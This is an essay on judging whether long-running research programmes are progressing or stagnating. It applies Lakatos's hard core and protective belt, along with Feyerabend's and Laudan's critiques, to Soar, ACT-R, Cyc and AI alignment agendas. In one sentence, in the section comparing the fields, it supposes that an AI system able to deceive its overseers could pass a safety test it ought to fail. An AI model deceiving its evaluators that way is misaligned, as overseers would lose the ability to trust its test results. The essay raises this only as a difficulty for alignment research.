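# Judging whether a long-running alignment research programme is progressing or stagnating

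## What is a long-running research programme, and why is its progress hard to judge?

A research programme is a series of theories or systems that researchers build over years on the same central commitments. Examples include Newtonian physics and the attempts to write a general mind in software, some of which have been going for more than forty years. A programme can run for decades without reaching its goal while its members, critics and funders disagree about whether it is getting closer. The same disagreement now arises in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Much of that work takes years, and some of it concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

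The problem tends to come up when a team asks for funding. Suppose a team has worked on one approach for eight years and wants funding for five more. It has written thirty papers and built some tools that other groups use, but it has no solution. Its leaders have a reasonable explanation for every setback. The funder has to decide whether those eight years brought the solution nearer, and can't tell from the papers, because a team two years away from success could have submitted the same application as a team that will never succeed.

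### Hard core and protective belt

The usual vocabulary for research programmes comes from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. His *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968) divides a programme into two parts. The hard core is the set of commitments that researchers will not give up, because without them it would be a different programme. The protective belt is the set of secondary assumptions that they adjust when results conflict with the programme.

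Lakatos's example was an imaginary planet that strays slightly from the path astronomers calculated for it. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation are the hard core. The stray planet doesn't refute them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains, the laws alone predict nothing about the night sky. A prediction also needs assumptions about which bodies exist, how heavy they are and how they move. So the Newtonian keeps the laws and changes an assumption, proposing that a small unseen planet is pulling the first one off course. He works out where it should be and plans a bigger telescope to look for it. If the telescope shows nothing, he can propose that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the planet and send a satellite to look for the cloud. If the satellite finds no cloud, he can still doubt its instruments.

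That sounds like a man making excuses. Lakatos meant it as a picture of science going well, because each adjustment produced a new claim that somebody could check, and every so often a check came out right. (He called such a programme progressive, and one whose adjustments only absorb failures degenerating.)

In real astronomy, explaining an irregular orbit by proposing an unseen planet has both succeeded and failed. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where calculations from the irregular orbit of Uranus had put it. Urbain Le Verrier, who had done one of those calculations, later used the same method to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, proposing an unseen planet near the Sun. Astronomers searched for that planet for decades, but it does not exist, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually accounted for the orbit without it. Le Verrier had worked from the same hard core both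 times, and in 1860 nobody could have told from his reasoning alone that the second explanation would fail.

### Three attempts at a mind in software

A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories and processes, implemented as software, that is meant to support all of a mind's abilities. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, stresses that an architecture is not a method for solving any particular problem. Programmers write an agent on top of the architecture and give the agent knowledge about a task. The architecture determines how the agent stores that knowledge, learns from experience and chooses what to do next.

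The builders expected this to take decades because they wanted to build a whole mind. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI and of Soar, listed what an architecture must achieve. According to *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016), his list includes flexible behaviour, real-time operation, a large knowledge base, learning, language and self-awareness. Newell wanted one system to do all of it. *Scientific Styles* (Martin, 2022) reprints part of a 1991 talk in which he contrasted scientists who choose a new objective every five years or so with scientists who take on a single ultimate question. His own question was the nature of the human mind, and he expected it to last him "all the way to the end". On that timescale, a project with no solution after eight years is still at an early stage.

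Soar dates from the early 1980s. In *Soar*, Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1986) described the ultimate goal of such work as providing the foundation for a system capable of general intelligent behaviour. The project's website still states the intention that Soar have all the capabilities of a general intelligent agent. The programme's hard core includes the hypothesis that a mind has enough regularity above the level of neurons for a mostly symbolic system to capture it.

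ACT-R has a similar structure to Soar but a different purpose. According to Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, ACT-R's main goal is to model human behaviour, while Soar's is to build general AI agents. A good ACT-R model should therefore make the same mistakes as people, even though someone building useful agents would want to remove them.

Cyc's researchers set out to write down common sense by hand in a knowledge base, a huge collection of formal statements that a program could reason with. The title of the project's founding paper, which Lenat and Marcus cite in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), names two obstacles: brittleness, meaning that programs fail on anything slightly outside their speciality, and the slowness of getting knowledge into a machine. Cyc's progress is hard to judge because observers disagree about its aim. Kotseruba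 and Tsotsos write that it makes no claims about general intelligence, while *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes four decades of work in the hope of "true human-like intelligence".

### Alignment agendas

An alignment agenda is a multi-year line of research meant to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Arb Research, which publishes an annual review of technical AI safety, sorted work from the year to November 2025 into about 70 agendas. It grouped the work loosely, by similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators".

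One of the larger agendas is reverse engineering. Its researchers break a trained neural network into components, describe what each computes, and test the description by intervening on the network. They hope to predict how a model will act in new situations and to change its goals safely. In debate, another agenda, AI systems argue against each other so that people can get reliable answers from systems they don't trust. Its researchers are betting that, in the limit, true claims are easier to argue for compellingly than false ones. Vanessa Kosoy and a few others pursue the learning-theoretic agenda, which is pure theory. They want to develop a mathematical account of agents that covers both humans and AI, and then a list of requirements for training an aligned system.

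Lakatos's terms fit debate quite well. The number of rounds and the choice of judge belong to the protective belt, so researchers can change them freely. The assumption that truth has an advantage over falsehood belongs to the hard core, and if it turned out to be wrong, there would be no agenda left. Other agendas are harder to divide this way. The extreme case is what Arb Research calls iterative alignment, the routine adjustment of models by optimising their outputs. Arb estimates that it has more than 500 full-time staff and describes it as "leaderless", so it's not obvious who could say what its hard core is.

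### Persistence, entrenchment and what to count

Productive persistence means continuing through a period without success while still gaining knowledge that bears on the goal. Entrenchment means continuing because of commitment, habit, money or identity after the evidence has stopped supporting the work. Newton is a fair example of productive persistence. According to Lakatos, the mathematics of treating the Sun and planets as solid balls instead of points delayed the *Principia* by more than a decade. A reviewer in year eight would have found no book, but the delay came from a difficulty within the theory, and Newton improved the theory by working through it.

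Karl Popper, whose philosophy Lakatos was revising, thought honest researchers should say in advance what would make them give up, and should not try to entrench their position. Yet Popper also conceded, in a footnote that Lakatos quotes, that a scientist who drops a theory at the first trouble never finds out how strong it was. Both points seem right, but they conflict. Persistence probably differs from entrenchment in what researchers learn from a bad year. If they learn where their method breaks and why, they have learned something about the goal even though they are no nearer to a working system. They may not have if all they produced was more output of the same sort. Researchers can become entrenched without acting in bad faith, and the same group can alternate between persistence and entrenchment.

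Counting the wrong things can hide whether a programme is progressing or stagnating. Input measures count what a programme has put in or produced, such as rules written or papers published, while outcome measures track whether it is getting closer to its stated goal. Kotseruba and Tsotsos gathered more than 900 practical projects from 84 architectures, and the Soar project's publication list for 2025 includes work on factory assistants, lane changing in driverless cars and teams of drones. These systems were useful to someone, but they are weak evidence of progress towards a general mind. They are weaker still because, as Kotseruba and Tsotsos warn, publications often leave it unclear whether an ability comes from the architecture or from something custom-made for one application.

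Counting outputs has the same problem in alignment. Arb Research's review lists 33 outputs for reverse engineering and six each for debate and the learning-theoretic agenda, but a funder can learn almost nothing from these counts about which is closest to working. The review grew from about 300 links in 2024 to about 800 in 2025, which its compilers said was because the field had grown and they had looked harder.

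Outcome measures are better, but they can be too lenient. After forty years with Soar, Laird scored it against a list of capabilities drawn partly from Newell's, and marked eight "yes", five "partial" and two "no". He wrote that an optimist would call that well past halfway, but it felt to him as if essential elements were still missing. He gave two explanations. A "yes" meant that a capability existed and had worked on several tasks, not that it was broad enough for any task an agent might meet. The agents also still could not build themselves up from their initial knowledge to competence across many tasks without close human guidance. That ability is much closer to the original goal than anything a checklist of components can measure. Cooper and Shallice, who were outsiders, had reached a harsher verdict long before. In *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition*, they called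 Soar an impressive body of research but concluded that it did not stand up to close scrutiny as a unified theory.

### Two ways to be wrong

The funder with the eight-year team on the doorstep can stop a programme that would have succeeded, or continue one that will not.

If the funder wrongly stops the programme, most of the harm falls on the people who would have used the result, and they never find out what they lost. The researchers lose their jobs and take the group's unwritten know-how with them, so anyone who revives the idea starts with less knowledge. The funder is hardly harmed, because it has saved its money and nobody can show what five more years would have produced.

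If the funder wrongly continues a programme, it loses money that would have supported rival approaches, and junior researchers spend their formative years on methods that lead nowhere. The senior people, who usually argue for continuing, may lose least while the grant lasts. In alignment, developers may also come to rely on a method that doesn't work, and then everyone affected by their systems bears the consequences.

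A failed programme does not prove that funding it was a mistake. Suppose ten teams each ask for $1 million, each has a one-in-ten chance of success, and each success is worth $30 million. Funding all ten costs $10 million for an expected return of $30 million, so it is the right policy, even though about nine of the grants will look like errors afterwards. If each team's chance were one in a hundred, the expected return would drop to $3 million and the policy would be a bad one, but the ten applications might read exactly the same. A sign of progress is useful if it helps funders tell these two situations apart.

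### How far the comparison goes

Cognitive architectures are a useful comparison for alignment mainly because they too had a distant goal and few decisive tests on the way to it. Kotseruba and Tsotsos attribute the difficulty of comparing architectures to the lack of a clear definition or general theory of cognition, which left each project to start from its own premises. Alignment has no agreed test that would show a highly capable system to be safe, and a system able to deceive its overseers might pass a test it ought to fail. In both fields, small committed groups do much of the work, so the people who understand an approach best are often those with the most to lose if it is judged unfavourably. Cognitive architectures also have a record several decades long, which no alignment agenda has yet.

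The comparison with cognitive architecture research is weak in other ways. Nobody needed a general cognitive architecture by a particular date, but alignment methods may have to work before AI systems become too capable to correct, which changes how harmful it is to misjudge a programme in either direction. Alignment researchers also study models that developers replace every few months, whereas Laird in 2022 was still trying to match the same human mind that Newell studied in 1983. Arb Research lists one agenda motivated by the worry that today's methods for reading a model's internals, which assume linear algebra on graphics chips, may not carry over if later AI runs on something else. An alignment agenda can therefore look erratic or suddenly obsolete for reasons that have little to do with how well its researchers were doing.

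Most surveys return to the same dozen or so architectures, Soar and ACT-R among them, although Kotseruba and Tsotsos put the total at around three hundred, with at least a third still active in 2016. Few projects last forty years, and what kept these ones running, such as a good leader or a patient military funder, need not be what moved them forward. None of the three has reached a general mind, so their records can show what a long programme looks like without success, but not whether a programme on its way to success would have looked any different at the same age. Judging that requires a case that seemed stalled and then worked, and neural networks are the obvious candidate.

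## What tests of progress have philosophers of science proposed?

Under Popper's test, which is the simplest, scientists agree in advance what result would refute a theory and drop the theory if they see that result. Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, accepted that one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. But he didn't think a whole research programme could be judged that quickly, so he tried to develop a test that could judge one.

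### Why a failed prediction is not enough

The trouble is partly logical because, as with the stray planet, a failed prediction shows only that the hard core and the auxiliary assumptions in the protective belt are not all true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, researchers are logically free to choose which of them to give up. Lakatos called the policy of sparing the hard core the programme's negative heuristic.

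Historical cases also count against Popper's rule. Newton's theory could not properly account for the motion of the Moon when he published it. Within about a year of Einstein's first paper on relativity, the physicist Walter Kaufmann had measurements that contradicted the theory. Scientists who followed the rule strictly would have dropped both theories. Lakatos thought that every programme has failed predictions at every stage, so we can't tell good programmes from bad ones by whether they have any.

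Popper knew that scientists can always rescue a theory by adding assumptions, and he tried to rule out rescues that only explained away a failure. Lakatos based his own test on this restriction, asking what kinds of changes researchers make when a prediction fails and what they gain from those changes.

### Progressive and degenerating changes

Lakatos applied his definitions to a series of theories, T1, T2, T3 and so on. Researchers produce each theory from the one before by changing the auxiliary assumptions to deal with an anomaly, meaning a result that the earlier theory got wrong. Each theory must also keep whatever content of its predecessor has survived testing. In his 1970 paper he defined the terms this way:

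- A series is theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts some novel, "hitherto unexpected" fact.
- A theoretically progressive series is also empirically progressive if tests confirm some of those predictions.
- A series that meets both conditions is progressive, and any other series is degenerating.

Lakatos counted a fact as novel only if earlier knowledge made it improbable or even impossible. Someone who generalises from "this swan is white" to "all swans are white" will find more white swans, but Lakatos did not count those as novel.

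Lakatos's favourite success was the prediction of Halley's comet. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to conclude that the comet of 1682 was moving in a long ellipse and would return around the end of 1758. The comet did return. Kepler had thought that comets travelled in straight lines, so nobody who held his view had any reason to expect this. Halley gave only a rough date, not a time calculated to the minute as Lakatos wrote, and the pull of Jupiter and Saturn delayed the comet's closest approach to the Sun until March 1759. The prediction was still new and observers confirmed it, so it met both of Lakatos's conditions for progress.

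Le Verrier's planet near the Sun was theoretically progressive only. It gave astronomers something new to look for, and they never found it.

Lakatos used Marxism as an example of a programme that only absorbs failures. Its early supporters predicted that the working class would become poorer in absolute terms and that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society. Instead, living standards rose and the revolution happened in Russia. Marxists explained the rise in living standards with a theory of imperialism, and they also had an explanation for why the revolution happened in Russia. According to Lakatos, they devised both explanations after the event, and neither led to successful new predictions.

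Strictly by the definition, Le Verrier's change was degenerating too, since it met only one of the two conditions. Lakatos avoided so harsh a verdict on one unlucky guess by judging the series as a whole and not requiring every step to succeed.

In a 1971 essay on the history of science, Lakatos restated the test in terms of timing. A programme is progressing as long as its theoretical growth anticipates its empirical growth. It is stagnating if its theory lags behind, so that its members can only explain chance discoveries, or results that a rival programme predicted, after the fact.

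A footnote in the same essay adds a further condition. A programme can degenerate even while its new predictions succeed, if the changes that produced them were patches and did not come from the programme's own plan for what to do next. Lakatos called this plan the positive heuristic. His best illustration is Newton's series of models. Newton started with a single point-like planet going round a fixed Sun, which he knew was wrong because his own third law required the planet to pull on the Sun as well. He then let both bodies move around their common centre of gravity, added more planets, and replaced the points with solid balls, a step that took him many years. He could foresee most of this work from the theory itself, without waiting for astronomers to report problems. Max Planck's radiation formula of 1900 is the opposite case. Planck was unhappy with it because he thought it arbitrary,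 and Lakatos agreed, though Popper's followers would have called it a bold guess.

Lakatos later loosened his definition of a novel fact. Astronomers had known about the oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein's theory explained it, so under the original definition the explanation did not count in the theory's favour, which seems wrong. In a paper published after his death, Lakatos accepted an amendment by his co-author Elie Zahar. Under the amendment, a known fact counts as novel if no rival programme predicts it and nobody designed the hard core to explain it. This helps in a field like psychology, where many of the facts are old. But it also requires an outsider to find out what the designers meant the hard core to explain.

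Some programmes make no predictions about nature. Rudolf Carnap, for example, wanted to show how facts can partly confirm a scientific theory. He had to solve smaller problems first, which raised still smaller ones, and he solved enough of them for the work to look busy and successful to the people doing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he ended up with technical papers about drawing coloured balls out of an urn. Lakatos counted a change of problem as progress if the new problem was more interesting than the old one, but he objected when researchers ended up solving only problems they had created along the way. This version of the test probably suits people who build things better than the version about comets, though somebody still has to judge which problems are interesting.

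### Feyerabend's objection

Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend thought the test was empty. In *Consolations for the Specialist*, he pointed out that Lakatos gives a programme time to develop and judges it only with hindsight. Without a time limit, nobody knows when to apply such a standard, because what looks like degeneration may be the start of a much longer advance. Feyerabend called a standard with no limit a "verbal ornament". But if there is a limit, he asked, "If you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Any limit is open to the complaint Lakatos had made against Popper, that the rule rejects good theories too early.

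Stagnant programmes can recover. Gholson and Barker (1985), in *Kuhn, Lakatos, and Laudan*, describe relativity as strongly progressive almost from its founding in 1905, stagnant in the 1940s and 1950s, and active again in the 1960s, after radio astronomers discovered pulsars and quasars. A reviewer in 1955 could have correctly called the programme stagnant and still misjudged its prospects.

The test has also given a misleading result when Lakatos, its inventor, was involved in applying it. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, used it to assess research on why average IQ scores differ between groups. He concluded that the programme explaining the differences by environment was degenerating compared with the one explaining them by heredity. Thirteen years later James Flynn reported massive differences in scores between generations. Heredity could not explain these, because the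 higher scorers were the children and grandchildren of the lower scorers, and the environmental programme became the more progressive of the two.

### Does Lakatos's reply help a funder?

Lakatos replied in a note to the 1971 essay that a scientist may rationally stick to a degenerating programme until a rival overtakes it, and even after that, but may not deny the programme's poor public record. He saw nothing irrational in taking a risk, provided scientists did not deceive themselves about it. He accused Feyerabend of confusing the appraisal of a programme with advice about what to do.

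He then wrote that people who persist with a degenerating programme can mostly do so only in private, because journal editors should refuse their papers. "Research foundations, too, should refuse money," he added. He conceded in a footnote that such decisions would need common sense, would sometimes be controversial, and must be open to appeal.

This works well enough for a researcher with a secure salary, who can spend her own years on a long shot as long as she is honest about the odds. It works much less well for the foundation. If the foundation refuses to fund any programme that is degenerating, it does what Feyerabend warned against, and under that policy it would have abandoned relativity in the 1950s. If it decides to wait, the note gives no time limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Feyerabend's dilemma as unsolved.

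Even so, Feyerabend's conclusion seems too strong. A funder has a time limit whether or not a philosopher can justify one, because grants end and other people want the money. It has to decide whether a programme's record is better than those of the other applicants, not whether the programme is finished, and Lakatos's definitions help with that comparison. The funder has to choose how long to wait on some other basis, such as the cost of waiting.

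Withdrawing money is also a milder act than declaring a theory false. Lakatos said that a programme superseded by a rival can be "shelved", and some programmes survive this well. Relativity's equations were in print, and astronomers with a new kind of telescope made the discoveries that revived the subject. A programme that consists largely of a big piece of software and the unwritten knowledge of a dozen people would survive much less well, so withdrawing its money would do more damage.

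A worse problem is that Lakatos's two demands work against each other. He wanted the scores of rival programmes to be public at all times, and he wanted foundations to refuse money to programmes with a poor record. But he didn't say who should keep the scores, and the people with the best information are the programme's own members. Under that policy, a team will lose its grant if it admits that the last three versions of its programme predicted nothing new, but may keep it by overstating their results. A funder who wants honest scores would have to get them from somebody else or reduce the penalty for candour.

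A good record doesn't show that a theory is true either. Lakatos admitted that with enough resourcefulness and some luck, scientists can defend a false theory progressively for a long time. To connect a good record with truth, he had to assume without proof that progressive programmes tend to get closer to the truth. A funder who renews a grant because the last five years went well is similarly assuming that the next five will go well.

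### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

Gholson and Barker thought that Larry Laudan had remedied the faults in Lakatos's account. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Laudan proposed judging a theory by adding up the empirical problems it has solved, weighted by importance, and subtracting the anomalies and conceptual problems it has generated. Conceptual problems include internal contradictions and conflicts with other theories that scientists have good reason to believe. Novel predictions get no special credit, so a theory can do well by explaining facts that were already known.

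Laudan also distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means spending time working on it. Popper and Lakatos had tended to treat these as one decision. Laudan thought scientists should accept the theory with the best balance of problems solved minus problems generated, but could rationally pursue one whose balance was rising faster, even if it was still low. Suppose an established theory has solved 50 problems and generated 15, all equally important, and its balance of 35 has not moved for ten years. A young rival has solved nine and generated four, for a balance of five, and two years ago it had solved none. A scientist could rely on the established theory in her teaching and work on the rival in her laboratory without contradicting herself.

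A grant is a decision to pursue a line of research, so an applicant need not show that the theory is true or that the method already works. This gives a new programme a fair chance but is harder on an old one, because the same modest balance of solved against unsolved problems is much less impressive after twenty years than after two. The comparison is less reliable than it looks, though, because there is no agreed way to count or weight problems, and a young programme usually solves its easy problems first, which makes its early rate of progress misleadingly high.

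Later philosophers have asked separately whether a theory is worth pursuing. Some consider both how much the theory has grown so far and the resources it has for dealing with its open problems. The cost of testing also matters. Charles Peirce had already argued in the nineteenth century that it can be right to run a cheap test of an unlikely idea before an expensive test of a likely one.

Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift in 1912, but most geologists rejected it until the 1960s, partly because nobody knew of a force that could move continents. In *Rationality and Irrationality in the History of Continental Drift* (2012), Dunja Šešelja and Erik Weber argue that the theory was nonetheless worth pursuing, and that it was irrational to deny this. If they are right, a foundation in 1930 could have disbelieved Wegener and still had good reason to pay for an expedition. That conclusion is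 easier to reach about a theory that was later accepted. The criteria for judging whether a theory is worth pursuing would be more convincing if somebody tested them on many forgotten theories and found that few of the failures met them.

### Cognitive architectures as research programmes

Psychologists ran into Popper's problem when they began to build cognitive architectures, which are software models of the whole mind. Schultheis notes in *Computational and Explanatory Power of Cognitive Architectures* that an architecture does not account for any experiment directly. Researchers have to add knowledge about a particular task to build a model within the architecture, and only that model can account for an experiment. If a model of mental arithmetic is slower than real people, its author can blame the added knowledge instead of the architecture. Critics complained that no experiment could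 refute an architecture, so it was hardly a scientific theory.

In 1990, Newell replied that the critics were using the wrong standard. He argued that architectures are theories that develop over time, and that people should judge them as Lakatos judged research programmes. This standard suited Newell, who expected his question to last a lifetime, but it also committed him to showing that Soar's changes were progressive.

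*Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* argued in 1995 that Newell's approach did not deal adequately with the difficulties that had beset the grand psychological theories of the 1930s, or with a newer one called irrelevant specification. To get a program to run, programmers must settle many details on which their theory is silent. A reader may then be unable to tell which lines of code are claims about the mind or, in Lakatos's terms, to distinguish the hard core from the protective belt.

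Richard Cooper, one of the two critics who wrote that paper, took Newell at his word and in 2006 published case studies of Soar and ACT-R as Lakatosian programmes. He found that both broadly fitted the model, but each had gone through some changes that failed Lakatos's criteria, Soar more often than ACT-R. He had to work out ACT-R's hard core himself, because its developers had never used Lakatos's vocabulary. According to Schultheis, he found it in a list of "preconceived notions" that ACT-R's founder, John Anderson, had published in 1976, including the separation of factual knowledge from knowledge of how to do things.

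Cooper (2007), in *The role of falsification in the development of cognitive architectures*, concluded that an architecture nobody can refute directly can still develop scientifically if its builders follow broadly Lakatosian principles, though the Soar architecture had followed Lakatos only loosely. He argued that the positive and negative heuristics help both to guide an architecture's development and to evaluate its research programme, including its potential.

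Funders most want to know about a programme's potential, and the positive heuristic is the only part of Lakatos's test that bears on it before the programme has had any success. An evaluator can compare a programme's plan at some date with what the programme did next. If the next version contains what the plan called for, and its builders had expected the difficulties they met, they are in a position similar to Newton's when he moved from modelling planets as points to modelling them as solid balls. If the builders keep adding components that the plan gave no reason to expect, each because a particular model had failed, they are patching. The plan may also have run out, so that nobody can name a next step that follows from the core. An evaluator can check for any of this in year eight, and the check works for a programme that aims to build useful agents rather than predict human behaviour.

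Lakatos required a progressive programme to predict unexpected phenomena, which is a stricter test than counting successes. When Schultheis later assessed ACT-R, he counted a change as theoretically progressive if it allowed the programme to account for more phenomena than before, whether or not they were unexpected. By that standard, a programme can progress simply by accumulating models.

A coherent plan doesn't guarantee success, since a team can carry out a sensible plan for an impossible goal. Carnap's successive sub-problems also came from his original problem. The check is also easy to bias, usually by accident. Lakatos's history of chemistry includes a programme based on William Prout's idea that the atomic weights of pure elements are whole numbers, with a plan for overturning the faulty theories behind the measurements that disagreed. Prout never stated that plan; Lakatos reconstructed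 it long afterwards, and acknowledged that a programme's content, as well as its success, often becomes clear only with hindsight. A historian may work that way, but a funder who lets a team describe its plan after finishing the new version will nearly always find that the version fits. The comparison needs a plan that the team wrote down and dated before it started building.

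## Did Soar change when its results called for it?

In 1986 Soar's founders, Laird and colleagues, made a forecast that outsiders can still check. They listed abilities that Soar lacked: deliberate planning, taking on new tasks by itself, inventing new ways to represent a task, learning from instruction or reading, recovering from errors in what it had learned, and interacting with an outside environment. They wrote that any of these might force them to modify the architecture, but they expected to achieve most of them without major extension because a few simple parts had already done a great deal.

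### How early Soar worked

Early Soar had two memories. Working memory held the current situation, including the goal, the state of the problem and anything the agent had just worked out. Long-term memory held rules, each with conditions and actions. When a rule's conditions matched the contents of working memory, the rule fired and added something to them. All matching rules fired together, so the agent had to choose between operators, the steps it could take next, rather than between rules. Some rules proposed operators, and others added preferences, for instance that one operator was better than another. A fixed procedure, with no knowledge of any particular task, then used the preferences to pick an operator.

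The founders' usual example was the eight puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three board with one empty square. Suppose the empty square is in the middle of the bottom row.

1. Rules propose three moves. The tile on the left can slide right, the tile on the right can slide left, and the tile above can slide down.
2. No rule prefers any of the three, so the procedure can't decide. This is an impasse, and in this case a tie.
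3. Soar automatically creates a subgoal, which is to break the tie. The agent works on it with the same cycle of rules and operators, trying out moves on an imagined board. If it gets stuck again, Soar creates another subgoal inside the first.
4. The agent finds that sliding the upper tile down would put it on its final square. Its rules for judging positions turn this into a preference for that move.
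5. The preference settles the original decision, so Soar drops the subgoal, along with any comparisons the agent had not finished.
6. Chunking traces the preference back to the facts about the original board that it depended on. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the preference becomes its action.

The new rule might be to prefer sliding a tile down if the square below it is empty and the tile belongs there. The rule doesn't mention the other seven tiles, because the reasoning never used them, so it applies to many boards the agent hasn't seen. In those positions the agent now decides at once, without an impasse. This generality depends partly on the programmer, though. Laird and colleagues noted that rules are most general when the programmer has represented independent features of the board separately.

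### One memory and one way of learning

Soar's founders were committed to uniformity, and they gave it one kind of long-term memory, made of rules, and one learning mechanism, chunking. In his memoir *In Search of Insight* (2025), Paul Rosenbloom, one of the three founders, recalls Newell's advice to listen to the architecture. Newell meant that researchers should find out whether the existing parts could produce a new ability before building a special part for it.

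Following the advice worked for several years. Chunking began as an account of how people get faster with practice, but Soar's founders soon tried it on a commercial task. *Research in Architectural Approaches to the Integration of Empirical, Analytic, and Episodic Learning* (Laird, 2005) describes how they rebuilt a substantial part of R1, a large program that configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation. R1 relied on many special-case rules. The Soar version reasoned from a more general understanding of the job, which made it slow until chunking turned the reasoning into rules and brought it close to R1's efficiency. By the early 1990s, chunking and subgoals together had also produced several kinds of planning without a planning module. Lakatos would probably have counted these results as progress, since nobody had designed chunking for either purpose.

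Facts were harder to learn. Suppose somebody tells a Soar agent that Ann Arbor is in Michigan. If the agent copies the fact within a subgoal, chunking builds a rule that has the fact among its conditions, because the result depended on it. That rule fires only when the fact is already in working memory, so it can't help the agent recall the fact. In 1987 Soar's founders found a way round this that they called data chunking. The agent rebuilds the fact from pieces it already knows and uses the original only to guide its search, so the new rule does not depend on the original.

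Rosenbloom thinks this was perhaps the most unexpected kind of learning to come out of chunking. Laird (2008), in *Extending the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, saw problems with it. The agent needed to know in advance what structures a fact might have. It also had to interrupt its task and cause an impasse on purpose, because chunking learns only from impasses. It could then recall the fact only if the cue matched the rule exactly. Laird could not see how a generally intelligent agent would come to do all this naturally.

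Work on major extensions began in 2002. Soar 9 has a semantic memory for facts and an episodic memory that stores snapshots of the agent's experience. An agent can search either one with a partial description, such as a room with a trash can, and get the best match. Soar 9 also has reinforcement learning, which adjusts numerical preferences according to reward, and the group built modules for mental imagery and emotion. For most of these parts, Laird explained why chunking could not easily have done the same job. Reinforcement learning, for example, has to adjust existing rules after every decision, whereas chunking only adds new rules, and only after an impasse.

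### Correction or surrender?

The 1986 forecast was too optimistic. Soar did gain planning without a major extension, but researchers had to change the architecture significantly when they connected it to robots and a flight simulator. Agents that learn tasks from instruction now commonly store those tasks in semantic memory, which early Soar did not have. On learning errors, Laird reported in 2022 that the project had completely rewritten chunking, with a design meant to keep the learned rules from being too general.

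There is a good case that Soar 9 gave up on Soar's original design. A single long-term memory and a single learning mechanism were among Soar's most distinctive features, and it now has several of each. ACT-R's founder had already separated memory for facts from memory for skills in 1976, so by Lakatos's test of timing, Soar was catching up with a rival.

The opposite case is that Soar 9 kept much of the earlier design. Rules still control behaviour, the new memories affect decisions only by putting structures into working memory, and impasses, subgoals and chunking all remain. The failure that prompted the change was also quite specific. An agent needs to pick up facts while it works, but data chunking made it interrupt its task to do so.

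That failure showed that Soar needed to change, but not how. In *Paul Rosenbloom on Cognitive Architectures*, an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) from about 2013, Rosenbloom agreed that the uniform versions of Soar were not capable enough. But he concluded that he should look for more general uniform mechanisms, and he built a second architecture, Sigma, whose single long-term memory can hold rules, facts and experiences. "Correction" seems the fairer word for what Laird did, as long as it is clear that he gave up part of the original core to make it.

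The correction was also late. Fifteen years passed between data chunking and the first work on the extensions. Laird's explanation was that "our architectures are prisoners of the tasks we study". Most research on architectures used short tasks like those in a psychology laboratory, in which an agent has little need to remember its own past, so the group could get good results for years without meeting the problem. Besides checking how a team responds to its failures, an evaluator should ask whether the team's tasks are demanding enough to produce the failures that matter.

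### Critics and customers

In *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995), Cooper and Shallice called for a different sort of change. They rejected Soar as a unified theory, called it "ill specified", and argued that unified theories needed rigorous empirical testing.

The project was slow to deal with the first complaint. Its developers had produced a formal specification in the early 1990s, but it was very low-level and nobody could run it, so nobody could check whether the software agreed with it. Laird reported in 2005 that a colleague had just started on a new one and had already found a few details of the software that might conflict with the theory. Rosenbloom concedes that the boundary between architecture and implementation is still fuzzy. He also writes that controlled experiments sometimes seemed like afterthoughts, done more for publication than as part of a plan,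 though he calls this an exaggeration. It is hard to see where the critique influenced the redesign, if it did. Laird's stated aim for Soar 9 was to add functionality, and he left its effect on Soar's standing as a unified theory for future work.

Soar did better with customers. In 1992 the group began building simulated pilots for large military training exercises. TacAir-Soar flew fixed-wing aircraft, and a sister system flew helicopters. Each pilot ran on its own copy of Soar and made decisions based on its view of the situation, messages from others and a large store of military doctrine. According to Rosenbloom, key observers had the impression that a person was controlling each aircraft. The pilots took part in the Synthetic Theater of War exercises of 1997 and 1998, and Laird started a company, SoarTech, to continue the work.

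This was a real test, and it pushed the developers to make Soar work in real time and with many agents at once. But it tested whether Soar could run a large body of expert knowledge fast enough to be useful, which falls short of general intelligence. The team took the project on when funding appeared, and Rosenbloom describes his own basic research as moribund by the end of it. A funder who looked only at contracts and demonstrations would have thought the late 1990s were Soar's best years.

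The project's recent output is also hard to interpret. Soar's *Publications* list has 21 entries for 2025 and 2026. Laird is an author of seven, none with Soar in the title. Three of those are about the Common Model of Cognition, a description of what several architectures share, and two are about agents that use large language models. James Boggs, whose University of Michigan dissertation is also on the list, has been working on how Soar combines visual and symbolic reasoning. Other researchers are using language models to write Soar's rules, or translating Soar models into a form that software can formally verify. Soar is clearly still in use, but Laird, its remaining founder, seems to be focusing more on ideas that apply across architectures. This could mean either that Soar's ideas have spread or that the architecture has few obvious next steps.

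### A year without progress

Rosenbloom had been badly stuck once before, as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon. He and Newell were studying the power law of practice, which describes how people speed up as they repeat a task. In its simple form the law is T = BN^(−α), where T is the time the task takes on the Nth attempt, and B and α are constants. If B is 20 seconds and α is 0.5, the first attempt takes 20 seconds, the fourth takes ten and the sixteenth takes five. They wanted a learning mechanism that would inevitably produce this pattern.

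Turning a sequence of steps into one new rule was easy, but Rosenbloom could not work out how to make an architecture learn the right rules at the right times, whatever the domain. For what seemed like at least a year he made essentially no progress, and he put his energy into an Othello program that reached world-championship level. He thinks a normal student would have given up and a normal supervisor would have lost patience, but he was too stubborn to consider quitting and Newell tolerated the lack of progress.

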